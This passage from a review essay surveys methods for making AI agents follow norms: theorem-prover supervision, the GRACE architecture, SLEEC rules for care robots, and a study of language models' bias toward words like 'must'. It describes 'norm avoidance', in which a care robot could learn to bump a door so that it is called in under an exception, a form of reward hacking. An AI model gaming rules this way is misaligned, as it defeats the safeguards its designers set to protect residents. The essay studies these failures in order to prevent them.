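*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) used the supervisor during training instead. The theorem prover's conclusions determine when the agent is punished, and the agent learns to avoid violations as an objective separate from its task. Neufeld reports that this works whatever the size of the punishment. That is possible if compliance takes priority and the task reward only decides between equally compliant policies. A punishment of 1 then works as well as one of 100, because neither is weighed against the reward for a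 delivery.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) places norms on an agent that maximises reward. Its logic can express probabilities, so a norm could require, for example, that the chance of entering a private room stay below 1%. This suits agents that cannot be certain what their actions will do. The work does not yet handle conflicts between norms.

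A trained agent may also find a way around a norm without violating it. The care robot must not enter a closed bedroom unless someone calls for help. If training rewards it for quick deliveries, it might learn that bumping into the door makes the resident call for help. The robot can then enter under the exception, and no violation is recorded.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this kind of behaviour *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns rewards in ways its designer did not intend. Its experiments distinguish cases in which the agent makes a norm inapplicable from cases in which something else does. They also vary whether the agent could reach its goal while complying fully. A designer needs the first distinction to tell a robot that answers a call for help from one that provokes it. The same facts hold at the moment of entry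 in both cases, so the supervisor would need a record of what caused the call.

### A separate policy for rescues

Dargasz's own design uses Horty's default rules to derive obligations, then handles positive duties and prohibitions differently. One rule links a person in the water to a duty to rescue them, and another links a person on the bridge to a duty not to push them. At each step, the agent proceeds as follows:

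1. It identifies the morally relevant facts in the current state.
2. It derives the obligations that follow from its rules, and checks whether a single action can satisfy them all.
3. If they conflict, it follows its priority order, or chooses at random if the order does not settle the matter.
4. If it has accepted a duty to rescue someone, a separate *rescue policy* takes control and the delivery waits.
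5. If it has accepted only prohibitions, the delivery policy stays in control and a shield blocks moves that risk breaking them.

The designer trains the rescue policy on its own reward, which never competes with the reward for deliveries, so the delivery reward can be 1 or 1,000 without affecting the rescue. The robot first uses the obligation to determine what it should be doing, then uses the policy it has learned to do it.

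The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a *moral judge*, which may be a person, a group or a program. If the robot keeps delivering while someone is in the water, the judge names the duty it neglected and the reason for it. The agent adds the missing rule and ranks it above the rules it had been following.

Dargasz built a prototype in a simulated grid world. Neural networks learned to deliver packages, carry out rescues and predict which moves would push someone off the bridge. A program acted as the judge and taught the agent to prioritize rescues over the ban on pushing. Dargasz reports that the agent learned the rules and their order of priority, and acted on the duties it derived. These results are good evidence that the components work together, but not that people could teach the agent as consistently as the program did.

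The shield was also quite limited, since it assumed that at most one move in any state could push someone into the water and did not look further ahead.

A more serious problem is how the design defines a conflict. In each state, only the move the rescue policy selects counts as carrying out a rescue. Suppose this move takes the robot onto the bridge, where someone is standing. Waiting one step might satisfy both duties, if the person on the bridge is about to leave and there is still time to save the one in the river. But waiting is not the selected move, so the program finds a conflict. With rescues ranked first, the robot pushes the person off the bridge unnecessarily. The rescue policy is rewarded only for rescues, so training does not discourage this. It would help to train the policy to rescue people as quickly as possible without pushing anyone, and to allow the faster route only when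 someone would die because of the wait.

### GRACE and the therapy assistant

Dargasz also worked on a more general architecture called GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, which is meant for agents of almost any design. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, divide an agent into three modules:

- The *moral module* uses default rules to determine which types of behaviour are permissible, such as "report the risk". Many different sequences of actions may belong to one type.
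- The *decision-making module* contains the original agent and chooses the action that best serves its goal within those limits.
- The *guard* checks whether the action belongs to a permissible type, and blocks it if not.

One example is a hypothetical therapy assistant based on a language model. It starts with two rules: protect private data and follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the moral module permits only protecting it. The assistant does nothing, and the guard detects no violation. A human adviser then objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above privacy.

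In the next message, the patient asks the agent not to intervene. Nobody has ranked the new rule against the rule about wishes, so the moral module permits either reporting the risk or respecting the request, and the decision-making module chooses between them. In the example, it chooses to call for help, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

This outcome depends on the assistant's goal. An assistant that a company had trained to keep patients in conversation might choose to respect the request. The duty to report has become one of two permitted options, and the module responsible for usefulness selects between them. Jahn and colleagues consider this an advantage because the module can estimate the real danger and the chance that an intervention would succeed. Leaving the choice to the module is reasonable when the norms are evenly balanced, but in a case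 of self-harm the adviser should set the priority before the assistant meets a patient.

The guard's test is also too weak when several duties apply together, because it only requires an action to fit at least one permissible type. Suppose a care robot has to keep a resident's diagnosis private and report her fall. If the robot does nothing, it keeps the diagnosis private and passes the test, even though it hasn't reported the fall. When duties are compatible, the guard should require the robot's behaviour to satisfy all of them. The guard would also have to propose reporting the fall if the agent did not, and Jahn and colleagues allow the guard to suggest alternatives.

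Jahn and colleagues say that two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, demonstrate feasibility. They are still developing the full architecture and plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and whether it can learn from human advisers.

### Triggers, responses, deadlines and exceptions

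Such designs need rules that people can write and check. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a method for this, known as SLEEC after the five kinds of norm in the title. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users write the rules together in a simple formal language. The main example is a prototype home-care robot that helps people with mild impairments to cook. Its rule about falls has four parts:

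| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The robot detects a person on the floor |
| Response | Call emergency support |
| Deadline | Four minutes |
| Exception | If the person does not assent, do not call for four minutes |

The rule combines an achievement obligation with a temporary prohibition that replaces it when the exception applies. Another rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The two rules can conflict. If a user falls at 18:00 and refuses help, the robot must not call before 18:04, but if the smoke alarm goes off at 18:01, it must call by 18:03. Software can find such conflicts by exploring the possible sequences of events. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the prohibition to one minute, which leaves time for the smoke alarm call.

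A second check reveals a worse fault in the exception. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the exception stops the robot from calling an ambulance for the people most likely to need one. The revised exception applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a way to test whether the person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

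The revised rule still has a gap. When a responsive user refuses help, the one-minute ban on calling replaces the duty to call. After that minute the robot is free to call, but this rule no longer obliges it to. If the user is still on the floor and loses consciousness five minutes later, the rule may not trigger again because there is no new fall to detect. The care team could add a rule that triggers when the person stops responding.

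All three sample rules for this robot start from a positive duty, including the third, which requires it to tell the user when it is time to eat. The only prohibition is in the exception to the rule about falls, so a shield alone would not be enough. Calinescu and colleagues propose using the rules both to label examples of compliance and violation in the training data and to constrain the finished robot's actions. These constraints can change without full retraining.

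They also describe how a model checker can find a goal that delays an obligation. In one candidate design, the engineers gave priority to finishing the current task. The robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. It takes three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to call for help, so it misses the four-minute deadline. Each action is permissible by itself, and the robot does eventually call. The fault is the order of priorities, which the engineers can correct before anyone uses the robot. As with the Nao robots, though, the check covers only a model, so it could miss a slow fall detector.

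### Language models and the word "must"

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may also have to recognise which sentences express obligations. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) tested whether language models rely too heavily on words such as "must" to identify obligations. Advice to take an umbrella when it rains, for example, often contains "should" but does not express a duty.

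They used two sets of sentences with 445 examples each, one about duties and the other about everyday matters that involve no real obligation. They presented the sentences with and without "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", and asked each model whether the sentence was *deontic*, meaning that it expressed an obligation. The table shows the share of sentences for which the models answered yes.

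| Model | Everyday, without the words | Everyday, with them | Duties, without the words | Duties, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 96% | 23% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% | 6% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 54% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma 9B | 1% | 89% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | 2% | 88% | 39% | 97% |

Park and colleagues summarise the result for everyday sentences as over 90%, but only the two GPT-4o models reach that figure. On average, the models answered yes for 86% of everyday sentences with "must" and 64% of those with "have to". They gave similar answers for sentences with negated forms such as "must not", which is less clearly a mistake because deontic logic treats a prohibition as an obligation not to do something.

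People respond to these words too, but less strongly than GPT-4o does. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear obligation), adding them to everyday sentences raised human ratings from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

One might object that "You must take an umbrella" is grammatically a deontic sentence, whether or not anyone has a duty. Park and colleagues partly answer this by also asking whether the sentence was an obligation and whether it required compliance in all cases. They found the bias with these questions too, and report that giving models worked examples with the reasoning behind the answers reduces it. All six models in the table date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

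For a care robot, missing a real obligation may matter more than inferring one that doesn't exist. GPT-4o recognised only 6% of the sentences about duties when they lacked keywords such as "must", while people gave such sentences an average rating of 3.11. Many of a robot's obligations arise from facts, such as a resident's fall, and the resident is unlikely to say that the robot "must" report it.

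The study asked models to classify sentences, not to act on them. A model might correctly identify a rule and still break it to finish a task, and measuring that requires giving the model a task that conflicts with a rule. But classification errors can affect behaviour if a robot uses those classifications to set its priorities. For example, it could treat "You must see this photograph" as an obligation and "I can't reach my inhaler" as a remark.
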